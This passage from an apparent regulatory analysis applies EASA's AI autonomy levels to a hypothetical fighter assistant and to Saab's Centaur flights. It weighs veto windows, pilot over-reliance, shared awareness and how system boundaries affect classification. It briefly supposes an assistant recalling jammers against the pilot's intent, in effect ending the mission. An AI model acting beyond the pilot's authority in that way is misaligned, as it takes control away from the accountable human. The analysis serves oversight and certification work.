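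The other difference is that the learned model in the radio example has finished its work once the pilot agrees. A model in a landing aid linked to an autopilot would keep measuring the runway after that, and each new measurement could change the aircraft's path.

The button press might send a fixed heading of 180 degrees to the autopilot, after which the learned model would play no further part. Or the assistant might keep tracking the missile, and tighten or reverse the turn as the missile manoeuvred. The pilot would then have approved a turn but not the later changes to it, so the assistant would be making decisions of its own, which takes it beyond 1B on either reading.

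The note also needs some limit on how broad the pilot's decision can be. It makes more sense if it covers only small steps that complete a choice the pilot has fully specified, such as entering a frequency. Suppose instead that a pilot presses a button that means "win this fight" and the machine flies the whole engagement. If pressing the button counted as the decision and the level depended only on who decided, the machine would be a 1B adviser, which EASA can't have intended.

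A turn to a fixed heading is hard to classify because the pilot has specified it completely, but the result is still a violent manoeuvre. EASA applies the higher level in doubtful cases, so this function is classified as 2A.

An applicant could try to avoid this by citing EASA's discussion of the taxiing system, where EASA writes that a system should generally take the level it most closely matches and that the applicant and regulator will settle each case together. But the applicant would have to explain why an assistant that flies an evasive turn is more like a system that suggests a frequency than like the taxiing system.

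EASA's 2026 documents give some support to 2A but do not resolve the contradiction. In its September conference paper, EASA described Level 2 with the phrase "automatic decisions or actions". This suggests that automatic action alone is enough for Level 2, although a one-line summary is weak evidence of what a detailed rule means. EASA's June announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change to the boundary between Levels 1 and 2.

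### Acting when the pilot doesn't object

With a veto window, the assistant acts unless the pilot objects in time, so it no longer needs approval. The aircraft makes the same turn whether the pilot has agreed to it, is looking at another display or has lost consciousness. EASA uses "authority" to mean deciding without approval, so this design cannot be 1B.

HAIKU's Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) is a published precedent. It uses a neural network to suggest the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. The order appears as numbers on the electronic strips that represent flights on the tower controller's screen.

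In Kirwan's example, a British Airways flight approaches faster than expected, which leaves too little time for a KLM flight to take off before it lands. ISA moves the British Airways flight up to second place, ahead of the KLM departure. The controller can ask for an explanation. Kirwan classifies ISA as 2A because it implements the change after "a certain short period of time" if the controller does nothing.

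Doing nothing probably has milder consequences in the tower than in a fighter. The system seems to implement the change by adopting a new order on the screen, and the controller would normally still have to clear each aircraft to land or take off. If changing a plan by default is enough for 2A, turning the aircraft by default should be at least 2A.

However, Kirwan's classification doesn't show that 2A is high enough for the turn. Kirwan summarises a 2A system as one that completes tasks "as demanded by the operator", and a 2B system as one that can take the initiative. By that summary, ISA is partly 2B, because the controller didn't ask for the new sequence. EASA's fuller definition is a better guide because it also includes shared situation awareness and a changing division of tasks at 2B, and a veto window provides neither.

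The remaining condition for 2A is that the pilot can cross-check the decision, and whether they can depends on the length of the veto window. Another HAIKU assistant, FOCUS, addresses the startle response, a temporary disruption of thinking after a sudden and unexpected event. According to Kirwan, this usually lasts about 20 seconds. A missile warning could cause it, although a fighter pilot over hostile territory at least partly expects one. A startled pilot might be unable to use a five-second veto window.

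Lengthening the veto window to 20 seconds would rarely be practical, because a missile closing at 1,000 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in that time. Even in five seconds, it covers 5 kilometres. The developer has to find a window long enough for the pilot to use the veto and short enough for the manoeuvre to work. If no length meets both requirements, the pilot has no usable veto, and level 2A becomes difficult to justify.

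### A turn that starts at once

Immediate execution avoids that delay, but the pilot then has to undo a turn instead of preventing it. An aircraft in a level turn changes heading at the rate

$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{v},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $n$ is the load factor, the number of g the pilot feels. At 250 metres per second and 5 g, the rate is about 11 degrees per second. A pilot who needs five seconds to notice the turn, understand it and reject it will find the aircraft 55 degrees off its old heading. Returning takes at least another five seconds. By then the fighter has lost speed, and the missile is ten seconds closer.

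The design still resembles EASA's automatic landing example, and that supports level 2A if "directed decision" is read broadly. But the pilot would get any explanation during the turn, and EASA wants it beforehand.

A developer could reduce the problem by having the assistant begin with a gentle turn. At 2 g and the same speed, the aircraft turns at about 4 degrees per second, so a pilot who overrode the assistant after five seconds would have to undo only about 20 degrees. The assistant could tighten the turn after that. The pilot would have something like a veto window, although the aircraft would already be turning, and an override would be more useful than in a full 5 g turn.

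### Centaur in the Gripen E

In the clearest real example of a machine combining advice with action in a fighter, the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E in May and June 2025 with Centaur, an agent that Helsing had trained by reinforcement learning. *AI on wings* (Nilsson, 2025), a presentation by Saab's head of advanced programmes, gives two goals for the project. The main goal was to put an agent into an ordinary production aircraft in less than six months, without special computers. The second was to find out whether the agent could beat a human in real combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight mainly with sensors and long-range missiles.

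The project began on 1 January, and Centaur first flew on 28 May. Nilsson describes the main scenario as a fight between two aircraft inside a set area, each supported by an airborne early-warning aircraft outside it. By the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Saab said in a statement reprinted by ArcticToday that the team varied the aircraft's starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off command-and-control data to test how well Centaur performed without it.

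In Helsing's account, the pilot switched on Centaur, which then had "full machine control" to carry out combat manoeuvres. It used data from the Gripen's own sensors to plan and fly them. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The Gripen E has one seat, so the same pilot supervised the flying and received Centaur's cues to fire. TWZ reports that the weapons were simulated.

The firing cue is a single recommendation, which is 1B because nothing happened until the pilot acted. The flying is closer to immediate execution with override, because the pilot approved the use of Centaur but not each turn, and Centaur decided when and where to manoeuvre.

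Centaur's flying therefore puts the whole system at level 2A on the broad reading. This is an inference from the companies' accounts, since neither Helsing's statement nor Nilsson's slides assign Centaur an EASA level.

On the narrow reading, Centaur would be 2B, because it made decisions as well as carrying them out. Helsing's phrase "human-machine collaboration" also resembles EASA's name for 2B, "human-AI collaboration". But the reported division of work was simple and fixed, with Centaur flying and the pilot firing, and there is no sign in the accounts that the two renegotiated it in flight. The safety pilot could intervene at any moment, for any reason, without waiting for an alert, which counts against 3A despite the phrase "full machine control".

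Test conditions made it easier for the pilot to keep full authority. The fight had one opponent and a defined area, and supervising Centaur was a large part of the pilot's job. In a real engagement, the pilot might also be talking to other aircraft, managing wingmen and watching for a second enemy. The override would work the same way, but the pilot would have less attention for deciding whether to use it.

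Nilsson lists target engagement among the actions Centaur can take, alongside manoeuvring and communication over data links, but on the 2025 flights the pilot kept the decision to fire. If a later version released weapons itself, the comparison with 1B would no longer hold for that function, and the developer would face legal questions that EASA's levels don't address.

### When the pilot nearly always agrees

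An approval or a veto protects the aircraft only if the pilot uses it well. Simulator evidence shows why pilots might come to follow such systems readily. One such system, FOCUS, detects startle from signs such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where emergency procedures suggest they should look, and highlights the right instrument. Kirwan reports that in two real-time simulations of a lightning strike, FOCUS helped startled airline pilots regain awareness and control quickly.

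This is evidence that guidance can help a pilot under time pressure, but it is not a test of over-reliance. To test that, the system would sometimes have to highlight the wrong instrument to see whether pilots followed it. The Munich tests of a mission planner have the same limit. Pilots rarely changed the planner's assignments, but it was so reliable that they may have been right to accept them.

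A simple calculation shows how over-reliance would affect two of the five designs. Suppose a share $e$ of the assistant's recommended turns is wrong. The pilot has time to assess a recommendation with probability $a$, and rejects a wrong one, having assessed it, with probability $d$. Suppose also that the pilot accepts every correct recommendation that there is time to assess. The share of all recommendations that lead to a wrong turn is then

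$$\text{button press: } ae(1-d), \qquad \text{veto window: } e(1-ad).$$

Requiring a button press also makes the aircraft miss correct turns when the pilot has no time to respond, which happens in a share $(1-a)(1-e)$ of cases. The veto window avoids this. The table uses invented values, with 10% of recommendations wrong and enough time for the pilot to assess 70% of all recommendations. The attentive pilot rejects half of the wrong recommendations they have time to assess, and the over-reliant pilot rejects none.

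| Per 1,000 recommendations | Attentive pilot | Over-reliant pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turns with a button press | 35 | 70 |
| Wrong turns with a veto window | 65 | 100 |
| Correct turns missed with a button press | 270 | 270 |
| Correct turns missed with a veto window | 0 | 0 |

Over-reliance adds 35 wrong turns in both designs. The veto window produces 30 more wrong turns than the button press for either pilot, because the extra turns all happen when the pilot doesn't respond. EASA's definition of authority concerns those occasions, since they show whether the machine can act without approval. How carefully the pilot checks belongs in the safety assessment, as in the radio example.

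The calculation also shows why a developer might accept the higher level. If missing a correct turn usually means being hit, avoiding 270 missed turns matters far more than preventing 30 wrong ones. The case for the higher level would be weaker if the assistant were wrong more often, or if an enemy learned to trigger false turns.

The pilot's intervention also might not improve the result. Nilsson summarises the contest between Centaur and human pilots as "50/50" in May 2025. Since the flight against the crewed Gripen D took place in June, that result presumably came mainly from simulators. With only seconds to judge, a pilot who overrides an agent of roughly equal skill may correct an error or introduce one.

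Practice would help, but the rate of development makes it harder to get. Nilsson describes a weekly cycle in which Helsing delivered a new version of Centaur, each with about 30 years of simulated flying behind it, and Saab tested it and reported back. A pilot who had learned where one version tended to go wrong might find that the next had different weaknesses. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work on the "ironies of automation" Kirwan reviews, argues that people who mostly monitor a machine need more training, because they have to be ready for rare but crucial interventions. For the test assistant, that training would have to include wrong recommendations, presented as quickly as they would be in combat.

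## Shared awareness and negotiation: where cooperation becomes collaboration

Once the test assistant acts for the pilot, it is at least Level 2A. Whether it reaches 2B depends on how the two work together. EASA describes collaboration in terms of five features. The machine holds part of the authority, shares situation awareness with the user, can reallocate tasks in real time, communicates in both directions and pursues a shared goal. Proxima, the virtual co-pilot, has all five, so the example doesn't establish which ones a system needs for 2B, and the test assistant might have only two or three.

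### Five features, taken separately

EASA gives the features different weight. Its guidance on the boundary between 2A and 2B lists three capabilities: taking over some decision-making authority, sharing situation awareness and readjusting task allocation in real time. The same guidance mentions shared goals and natural language only in the virtual co-pilot example. But elsewhere EASA includes a shared goal in its definition of collaboration and calls communication paramount. The answers in this table are inferences from that wording.

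| Feature | Does 2B require it? | Is it enough for 2B? | A lower-level system that could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial authority | Yes | Doubtful | The automatic taxiing system (2A) |
| Shared situation awareness | Yes | No | A threat display that the pilot can correct (1A) |
| Real-time redivision of tasks | Yes | No | A learned autopilot with separate speed and altitude modes (2A) |
| Two-way communication | Yes, but not speech | No | A tool that answers questions about tactics (1B) |
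| Shared goal | Yes, but it is hard to test | No | An adviser that helps a crew choose an airport (1B) |

Authority is the clearest requirement, because it also appears in EASA's table of levels and in its definition of "supervised". An assistant that waits for approval before every reassignment isn't 2B, however well it communicates. It is less clear whether authority is enough for 2B. EASA kept the taxiing system at 2A even though it reads back clearances without approval, but a readback is a small part of taxiing. An assistant that chooses which radar to jam has authority over a decision that could get the pilot killed, so the taxiing system is a weak precedent for classifying it as 2A.

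EASA describes shared situation awareness as a collective understanding that people and machines reach by gathering, exchanging and interpreting information. The exchange has to run in both directions, so a screen that only shows the pilot the assistant's threat picture is not enough. EASA also expects the shared picture to reflect the user's own view of the situation, and the system to change its picture when the user asks. A threat display that accepted such corrections would meet the condition for shared awareness, but it might still only organise information.

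Redividing tasks isn't enough to make a system collaborative either. Many autopilots let a pilot hand over speed and keep altitude, or the reverse, at any time, and a learned version of one would not be 2B for that reason alone. The more demanding part of EASA's objective is that when the division changes, each member should know how much the other is aware of. A pilot who takes back the jammers needs to know if one has failed, and the assistant needs some indication that the pilot is free to manage them. Flexible task-sharing therefore depends partly on shared awareness, although EASA lists the two separately.

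The feature counts even if pilots seldom use it, as in the Munich simulator experiment, because the level reflects what a system can do.

Even an assistant without speech needs a way for the user to respond to it. EASA wants a collaborative system to process a rejected proposal in complex but normal situations, and to act on the user's arguments in abnormal ones. A "reject" button would satisfy the first requirement, but the second needs a more detailed input, such as a menu where the pilot can indicate that a jammer has to stay in the north.

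The shared goal is the least useful of the five for classification. In the introduction to Issue 02, EASA describes the user and the system as working toward "a predefined shared goal". Its chapter on human factors is much looser and lets them pursue a common goal "or work individually on a defined goal". Also, nobody can observe a machine's goal directly, and the applicant writes it into the concept of operations.

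The assistant's behaviour is better evidence of its level. EASA expects a 2B system to recognise when the user's strategy is poor and to argue for a better one. If the pilot turned toward a second battery, a collaborative assistant would object and explain why, whereas one that only carried out orders would move the jammers to suit the new heading.

### Systems with only some of the features

Real designs are likely to have only some of these features. The following table applies the three capabilities in EASA's boundary guidance to five possible versions of the assistant.

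| Version of the assistant | Authority | Shared awareness | Flexible division of tasks | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses threats and recommends responses | No | Yes | No | 1B |
| Starts a new route by itself, with time for the pilot to check and cancel it | Little | No | No | 2A on the broad reading of "directed decision" |
| Carries out approved reassignments and accepts corrections | No | Yes | Yes | 2A |
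| Reassigns wingmen without approval and can't take in the pilot's corrections | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Reassigns wingmen without approval and accepts corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2B |

The disputed version lacks a capability that EASA uses to define 2B. A developer could conclude that it must be 2A, but it could also be a 2B system that fails one of the objectives for its level.

EASA's wording favours the developer, because the guidance defines the boundary by what 2B systems can do. But this would have a perverse result. If the developer took the last version in the table and removed the function that lets the pilot correct the threat picture, the assistant would become harder to supervise, yet its level would fall and the requirement to share awareness would no longer apply.

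It makes more sense to settle authority first. If the pilot can realistically cross-check every decision, the pilot has full authority and the assistant is 2A, even if it shares awareness of the situation with the pilot and divides tasks flexibly. If the pilot can't, the assistant should be at least 2B, and its developer has to supply the shared awareness and flexibility that make partial authority safe. EASA doesn't set out this order, and the taxiing system shows that EASA allows a 2A system a little authority. But the order fits EASA's instruction to assume the higher level in doubtful cases.

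### COMBI and the diversion experiments

In COMBI, the HAIKU project's diversion assistant, negotiation counts for more than authority. According to Kirwan, a crew looking for another airport has to consider the remaining fuel, whether the runway suits the aircraft, whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract there, and how easily the passengers could travel on. COMBI, trained by supervised learning, greatly shortens this search, and the crew can question its results.

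Kirwan's "2A/2B" rating rests on that negotiation and has some basis in Issue 02, where EASA lists "negotiation/argumentation" among the capabilities a system needs for efficient collaboration. But the three capabilities in the boundary guidance don't include negotiation, and COMBI lacks the first of them, authority, so as an adviser it still fits 1B best.

COMBI could reach 2A if it entered the chosen route into the aircraft's systems, for the same reasons as the button press in the missile example. To reach 2B, it would have to make a decision that the crew had not approved, such as heading for the best airport while the pilots were busy.

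The developers also describe the assistant partly as a source of advice. In reporting on the same HAIKU work, dos Reis, Hentati and colleagues (2024) call it a human-AI teaming assistant for "pilot decision support". The two terms are compatible if "teaming" refers to the style of interaction, but EASA's scale places decision support at Level 1B and teaming only from Level 2.

Villani and Andre's *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes a related experiment that separated the styles more carefully. The paper examines an assistant, apparently from the same project, for rerouting around bad weather. The pilot begins with an "intention", such as protecting passenger comfort, the airline's profit or the crew's own mental capacity, and the pilot and assistant use it to negotiate a route. The experiment had six pilots and compared decision support, cooperative assistance and collaborative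 assistance for the same kind of problem.

Those three categories correspond closely to levels 1B, 2A and 2B, which suggests that designers can offer the same function in any of the three ways. Six pilots are too few to settle which is best, though. If each pilot picked a favourite at random, at least four of the six would agree about 30% of the time, and at least five about 5% of the time, so only agreement among five or six pilots would be good evidence of a shared preference.

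If negotiation alone raised an advisory system to 2B, a developer could get a lower classification by removing the crew's ability to question the system, leaving them with the same authority but less information. It is better to treat that ability as a good feature at any level and reserve 2B for systems that also make decisions.

### Distinct goals or the same goal

*Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) summarises EASA's distinction as cooperation toward "distinct goals" and collaboration toward the same goal. Fabrice Drogoul is a human factors expert at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, and Philippe Palanque is a computer scientist in Toulouse.

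EASA's definition of cooperation mentions only the user's goal. The difference matters for an assistant that manages wingmen, because a developer might train it to keep them alive while the pilot wants to reach the target. These distinct goals would point to 2A under Drogoul and Palanque's summary, but they would fit neither 2A nor 2B well under EASA's text, because the assistant would not be serving or sharing the pilot's goal.

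EASA's version is safer to use. An assistant that sometimes holds back a jammer to protect it needs closer supervision than one that always puts the fighter first, so it would be odd if the conflict lowered its AI level.

Drogoul and Palanque's larger scheme, GUSPATO, is more helpful. It sets out seven relationships between a person and an automated system, according to who holds control, authority and responsibility. In the first three, the person creates the system as an object, uses it as a tool, and supervises it as an assistant, respectively. In the fourth, the two are partners who share authority and responsibility, and each can delegate tasks to the other and monitor the result. The last three mirror the first three with the roles reversed, so that the system supervises the person, then uses the person as a tool, and finally treats the person as an object.

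Level 2B falls between the supervised assistant and the partner. The machine holds some authority, as a partner would, but the user remains accountable. According to mefby, the human is still predominantly responsible at 2B in the 2026 draft. Drogoul and Palanque expect only the first three relationships, up to the supervised assistant, to be available in the coming years, and they think real collaboration in safety-critical work is far off.

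Their account of partnership also suggests checking whether the machine can give the pilot a task. The test assistant might find that a jammer can't cover the fighter on its present heading and ask the pilot to turn 20 degrees left. If the pilot can accept, refuse or suggest another turn, tasks pass in both directions. An assistant that could only receive tasks would look more like a subordinate. EASA doesn't require the machine to be able to give tasks, since its objective also covers a system that only accepts changes to the division of work.

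### What the pilot and assistant can negotiate

In Issue 02, negotiation is about how the team reaches its shared goal, which is predefined. EASA wants a collaborative system to propose alternatives when tasks or strategies are inconsistent, so that the team can still achieve that goal.

Kirwan goes further, observing that no AI system in civil aviation yet shares tasks with pilots and can "negotiate, make trade-offs, change priorities" and start tasks on its own initiative. Kirwan also describes intelligent assistants as able to form goals. In a passage on crew training, Kirwan describes crews and assistants negotiating how best to achieve goals, which is closer to EASA's definition. Readers who take the broader description as EASA's would expect a 2B assistant to be able to dispute the purpose of the flight.

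A combat example illustrates the difference. Suppose the pilot has to strike a target beyond the missile battery and plans to jam the battery's radar from the south. The assistant calculates that hills will block the signal and argues for jamming from the east. This dispute over how to suppress the radar clearly fits EASA's text. The pilot might reply that a friendly aircraft is operating in the east, and the two could settle on a third position.

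A proposal to arrive three minutes late in return for less risk is harder to classify, because the target stays the same but the balance between the mission and survival shifts. EASA suggests that a system's explanations might describe its trade-offs between operational needs, economic needs and risk, so showing the pilot the choice is consistent with its guidance. If the assistant altered the balance by itself, it would change the purpose of the route. In the earlier route-planning example, changing the penalty for lateness was enough to switch the recommendation, but the pilot would have seen only a new line on the map.

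Abandoning the strike would replace the goal, which neither the pilot nor the assistant may be free to do. Thales, which makes a tactical mission assistant, writes that in warfare the air mission commander may impose the mission's objectives and priorities. The pilot can normally break off if the aircraft is in danger, but the pilot and assistant can't agree on a different mission on their own.

Whether a recommendation to turn back conflicts with the goal depends on how the developer words that goal before take-off. The recommendation conflicts with "strike the target", but it follows from "strike the target unless the risk of losing the fighter exceeds 10%" when the risk is above that limit. The second wording is better for a fighter because it lets the assistant give an unwelcome warning without adopting a goal of its own. It also means someone with the proper authority has chosen the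 limit in advance.

A recommendation to abandon the strike doesn't by itself raise the assistant's level, because the pilot can ignore it. But if the assistant acted on its conclusion by recalling the jammers, the pilot would have to turn back or continue without cover, so the assistant would in practice have ended the mission. EASA's description of 2B doesn't cover that, because the assistant would no longer be working toward the shared goal.

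### When pilot and assistant see different threats

Many apparent disagreements about strategy arise because the two sides have different information. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes an experiment in which pilots used an AI system in a flight simulator to choose a diversion airport. The researchers told the pilots that the AI used only the information shown in its table, and encouraged them to consider everything they would on a real flight.

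In one scenario, the researchers had an answer ready for any pilot who asked which airports the airline preferred: Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. The AI ranked Hanover first and Düsseldorf third, but it didn't recommend Berlin because the weather there was slightly worse. A pilot who asked would have relevant information missing from the AI's table, and might quite reasonably choose Berlin because the airline found it acceptable, even though that choice could look like an error by the AI's criteria.

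For a fighter, the missing information could be the position of a missile battery. Suppose a wingman located a battery four minutes ago. The assistant estimates an 80% chance that it is still there and a 20% chance that it has moved to a second site. The pilot has just heard from another crew that it has moved, and puts the chance that it is still at the old site at 10%. The table gives invented risks for three routes.

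| Route | Risk if the battery is at the old site | Risk if it has moved | Average risk on the assistant's estimate | Average risk on the pilot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 2% | 20% | 5.6% | 18.2% |
| North | 15% | 3% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Long detour | 6% | 6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The assistant recommends the southern route and the pilot prefers the northern one because they have different information about the battery. Each choice is right given the information behind it, but they could argue about the routes for some time without discovering this difference.

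At Level 2A, the pilot can reject the southern route and fly north. This is adequate if the assistant only suggests routes. If it also controls the jammers, it may keep directing them at the old site while the fighter flies past the new one. The pilot might say "jam the battery", meaning the new site, and the assistant might acknowledge the order while still using the old one. EASA warns about this kind of mismatch in its guidance on spoken language, where a user may be dealing with something missing from the system's representation of the situation.

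A 2B assistant would have to accept the pilot's correction. Under EASA's wording, the shared picture should reflect the user's, and the system should be able to change its own picture on request. An assistant that followed this literally would replace its 80% estimate with the pilot's 10% and recommend the northern route. If the other crew was mistaken, this would raise the risk from 2% to 15%.

Under other objectives, however, EASA expects the system to strengthen the user's awareness and point out poor decisions. The assistant can do both if it adds the pilot's report to its evidence without deleting the wingman's detection. The display could show both sites, with the source and age of each report. EASA makes a similar recommendation for explanations, noting that two airline pilots need to know whether their weather information came from the same source.

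Comparing sources may also reveal a better choice. If $p$ is the chance that the battery is still at the old site, the average risk in per cent is $20-18p$ for the southern route and $3+12p$ for the northern one. The detour is safest when $p$ is between 25% and about 78%. Neither the pilot's nor the assistant's initial estimate was in that range, but a combined estimate probably would be. At 50%, the risk is 11% on the southern route, 9% on the northern route and 6% on the detour. The assistant could also send a wingman to look at the second site, which might establish where the battery is before the fighter has to turn.

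If there is no time to compare sources, decisions about the fighter should follow the pilot's picture, because the pilot can override the assistant and remains accountable. The assistant should then use the same picture for the jammers but keep displaying its own evidence.

### Testing whether awareness is shared

Regulators can't take a developer's word that a pilot and an assistant share situation awareness, so the developer has to measure it. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a common method for measuring a person's situation awareness. Researchers freeze a simulation at unexpected moments, hide the displays and ask the participant questions, such as where the nearest threat is and which aircraft will soon be in danger. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Kirwan calls SAGAT the principal method and says it covers the past, present and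 future.

To use SAGAT with a human-AI team, researchers would also need to record the assistant's estimates at each freeze and score them on the same questions. Suppose that, out of 20 questions, both the pilot and the assistant are right on 12, only the pilot on two, only the assistant on four, and neither on two. The pilot then scores 14 and the assistant 16.

The display may have contributed almost nothing to a shared awareness score of 12 out of 20. If the pilot and the assistant had never exchanged information, and their errors were independent, both would be right on $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of questions, or about 11 of the 20. A comparison with pilots who flew the same scenario without the display would be more informative.

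Agreement also has to be kept separate from accuracy. Drogoul and Palanque cite a vision system for finding runway debris with a reported accuracy of about 94%. By the counts they give, it missed 215 of 1,781 real objects, about one in eight, and reported 134 that didn't exist. A controller who relied on that system would agree with it completely and miss the same debris. Similarly, a pilot who copied the assistant's threat map would score well for agreement even if the map was wrong about a missile battery.

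EASA's objectives for human-AI teaming are broader than a questionnaire can cover. Most of them can be turned into simulator trials, as in these examples for the test assistant:

| What EASA expects of the system | Possible trial |
|---|---|
| Build its own representation of the situation | Compare its threat positions with the simulator's true positions |
| Strengthen the user's awareness | Question pilots who fly with and without the assistant |
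| Support shared awareness and change its picture on request | Have the pilot report that a battery has moved, and time how long the routes and jamming take to change |
| Argue for a better strategy and handle a rejection | Give the pilot a poor plan, then have the pilot refuse the assistant's alternative |
| Diagnose a problem and explain its consequences | Disable a jammer and check whether the pilot learns what the team has lost |
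| Detect a poor decision when time is short | Hide a second battery on the pilot's chosen route and see whether a warning comes in time |
| Change the division of tasks, or accept a change | Have the pilot take back one wingman in the middle of a jamming task |

The last trial should include a question about the assistant. After taking back the wingman, the pilot could say which tasks the assistant still has and where it estimates the battery to be. This would test whether the pilot meets EASA's expectation that each member know the other's level of awareness. A pilot could understand the enemy situation very well and still fail by assuming that the assistant was covering a radar it had never detected.

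JARVIS, a European civil aviation project, tested its cockpit assistant AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. The study examined how the assistant affects pilots' situational awareness and workload, and how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. A claim to 2B would also need evidence about the assistant's picture of the situation and how well it incorporates what the pilot knows.

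EASA's teaming objectives set no minimum score for shared awareness, so a developer would have to justify one. Two-seat fighter crews could provide a benchmark. A pilot and a weapons officer could fly the same scenarios and answer the same questions, and their results would show how much awareness two trained people share while a missile is in flight.

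## What counts as one system, and what the level changes

This report has so far treated the test assistant as one system, but a developer could submit the same software for approval as three systems. Much of the software would then get a lower level, even though the pilot would see the same screens and the wingmen would fly the same way. EASA's rules settle some of these cases and leave others to the authority's judgement.

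### From a list of users to a level

EASA's procedure has seven objectives. Six describe the system (CO-01 to CO-06) and the last one classifies it (CL-01).

Under CO-01, the applicant lists the users with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, and states whether the system cooperates with each user, collaborates with them, or does neither. The test assistant's only user is the pilot. If a controller on the ground also watched its threat picture, the applicant would add the controller to the list and state that the assistant neither cooperates nor collaborates with them. The assistant's level would stay the same, because the level depends on the most the assistant can do with any user.

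Under CO-02, the applicant should identify each user's goals and high-level tasks at the highest level at which the person and the machine interact. In a fighter, that level depends on the cockpit controls. If one button accepts a plan that includes the response, the route and the jamming, the pilot's single high-level task is to get past the missile battery. If the pilot handles threats, routes and wingmen on three pages and approves each separately, there are arguably three tasks.

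The applicant then determines what the system is (CO-03), using the definition from its field. For aircraft, EASA cites the industry standard ARP4761, which defines a system as a "combination of inter-related items arranged to perform a specific function(s)". Under this definition, three functions could belong to one system or to three separate systems. In air traffic management, EU law defines a functional system more broadly, to include procedures and people as well as equipment.

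CO-04 covers the concept of operations, including the conditions and limits within which the system will work. For the test assistant, one limit might be the largest number of wingmen it can manage. Under CO-05, the applicant documents how users contributed to the design. EASA suggests involving user representatives from planning through approval.

CO-06 is a functional analysis down to the lowest level, which shows where the learned models are. EASA's worked example is the Daedalean landing aid, which it divides into 22 functions. The neural network performs only two of them, finding the runway in the camera image and working out its geometry. Conventional parts do the rest, including tracking the runway between images and driving the display.

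One of those conventional functions signals when the pilot should abort the landing. That sounds like Level 1B advice, but EASA classifies the aid as 1A on the grounds that it suggests no action. EASA doesn't discuss this conflict, but the rule that leaves out parts without machine learning might explain it.

The applicant classifies the system and justifies the result under CL-01, after CO-03 has fixed the boundary of what gets a level. A developer who wants a lower level therefore has the most to gain at CO-03, and an authority that first looks closely at CL-01 may miss the importance of where the boundary was drawn.

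### The rules for hard cases

EASA gives four rules for classifying a system with several functions:

- Consider the high-level tasks, and don't slice the system into small functions.
- Leave out tasks that the human performs alone, and tasks assigned to other systems or subsystems without machine learning.
- Take the highest level that the system reaches at its full capability.
- Keep that level fixed, whatever the system is doing at a given moment.

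The rule against slicing protects only against assigning too high a level. EASA has no equally direct rule against dividing a product into separate systems so that most of it gets a lower level. The nearest safeguard is CO-02, because a developer who has identified one high-level task will struggle to justify three systems that each do part of it.

The virtual co-pilot Proxima is an example of the third rule. In its summary of use cases, EASA lists Proxima's automatic configuration of the aircraft at 2A and its communication and failure management at 2B, so Proxima as a whole is 2B. A developer can therefore show that parts of a system are at lower levels, but can't claim a lower level for the whole system.

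The exclusion for conventional software covers only tasks assigned to *other* systems or subsystems. But EASA groups a learned model with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, and calls the group an "AI/ML constituent". Code that turns a model's output into an order could belong to that group.

### Four ways to package the assistant

To compare the packagings, suppose the test assistant reassigns wingmen without approval and accepts corrections to its threat picture. It can also take over wingman management, or hand it back, as the pilot's needs change. Under the earlier analysis, its threat function would be 1B, its route replanning 2A and its wingman management 2B.

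| Packaging | Threats | Routes | Wingmen | Resulting level | What an authority could challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1B | 2A | 2B | 2B | Little |
| Three separate systems | 1B | 2A | 2B | 1B, 2A and 2B | Whether the three are really separate |
| One system with rule-based reassignment | 1B | 2A | Left out | 2A | Whether the rules act on a learned model's output |
| One system with reassignment banned by procedure | 1B | 2A | 2B | 2B | Any claim to 2A |

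If the assistant is classified as one system, all of it is level 2B because its wingman management is 2B. This option is the easiest to defend but the most expensive to maintain, because even a small update to the threat model changes a 2B system. The benefit is that the developer has to produce evidence about how the three functions work together, and a pilot in combat depends on them doing so.

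Splitting the assistant into three systems leaves wingman management at 2B but lets the threat function be 1B and the replanner 2A. This can make sense because different companies may supply the three, and a threat adviser that is ready two years before the others could save pilots' lives in the meantime.

An authority could object that the three depend on each other. In the test scenario, the assistant recommends avoiding the battery under cover of jamming, which requires a wingman that can jam. If the replanner's route scores also depend on jamming, a failure in wingman management could make the route dangerous. The authority could test this dependence by removing the wingman system and checking whether the safety evidence for the other two still holds. If it doesn't, the authority has good reason to treat all three as one system.

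The three systems also share the pilot's attention. Suppose that checking every decision would take 30% of the pilot's time for the threat system, 35% for the replanner and 45% for the wingman manager (the numbers are invented). Each developer could show that a pilot has time to check its product, but the three checks together would take 110% of the pilot's time. A pilot who could cross-check every decision by the replanner in its own trials could not do so while also checking the other two systems. An authority that accepted three classifications should therefore still require a trial with all three systems running.

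**Rule-based reassignment.** A developer could replace the learned wingman manager with written rules, such as "if a jammer fails, give its task to the nearest wingman with a working one". If the rules run in a separate subsystem, EASA leaves them out of the classification, and the assistant drops to 2A. The pilot might notice no difference and would have no more authority over the wingmen than before. The level still changes because Issue 02 deals with the problems of learned models, and conventional software has its own approval standards.

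Whether the lower level is justified depends on what triggers the rules. If the trigger is a jammer's fault message, no learned model is involved. But with a rule to "jam whatever is at the top of the threat list", the learned ranking selects the target and the rule only relays the order. The same is true of a conventional optimiser whose objective function comes from a learned estimate of risk. EASA expects the Daedalean aid's level to rise if someone links it to an autopilot, and linking a learned ranking to a rule that moves wingmen has the same structure. An authority would have a strong case for 2B here, provided the assistant also had the shared awareness and flexible division of tasks that 2B requires.

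In the last packaging, the learned wingman manager is installed and working, but the squadron's manual prohibits pilots from using it. The developer could argue for 2A because CO-02 concerns the tasks the applicant *intends* the user and system to perform together, and because applicants record limits on use in the concept of operations.

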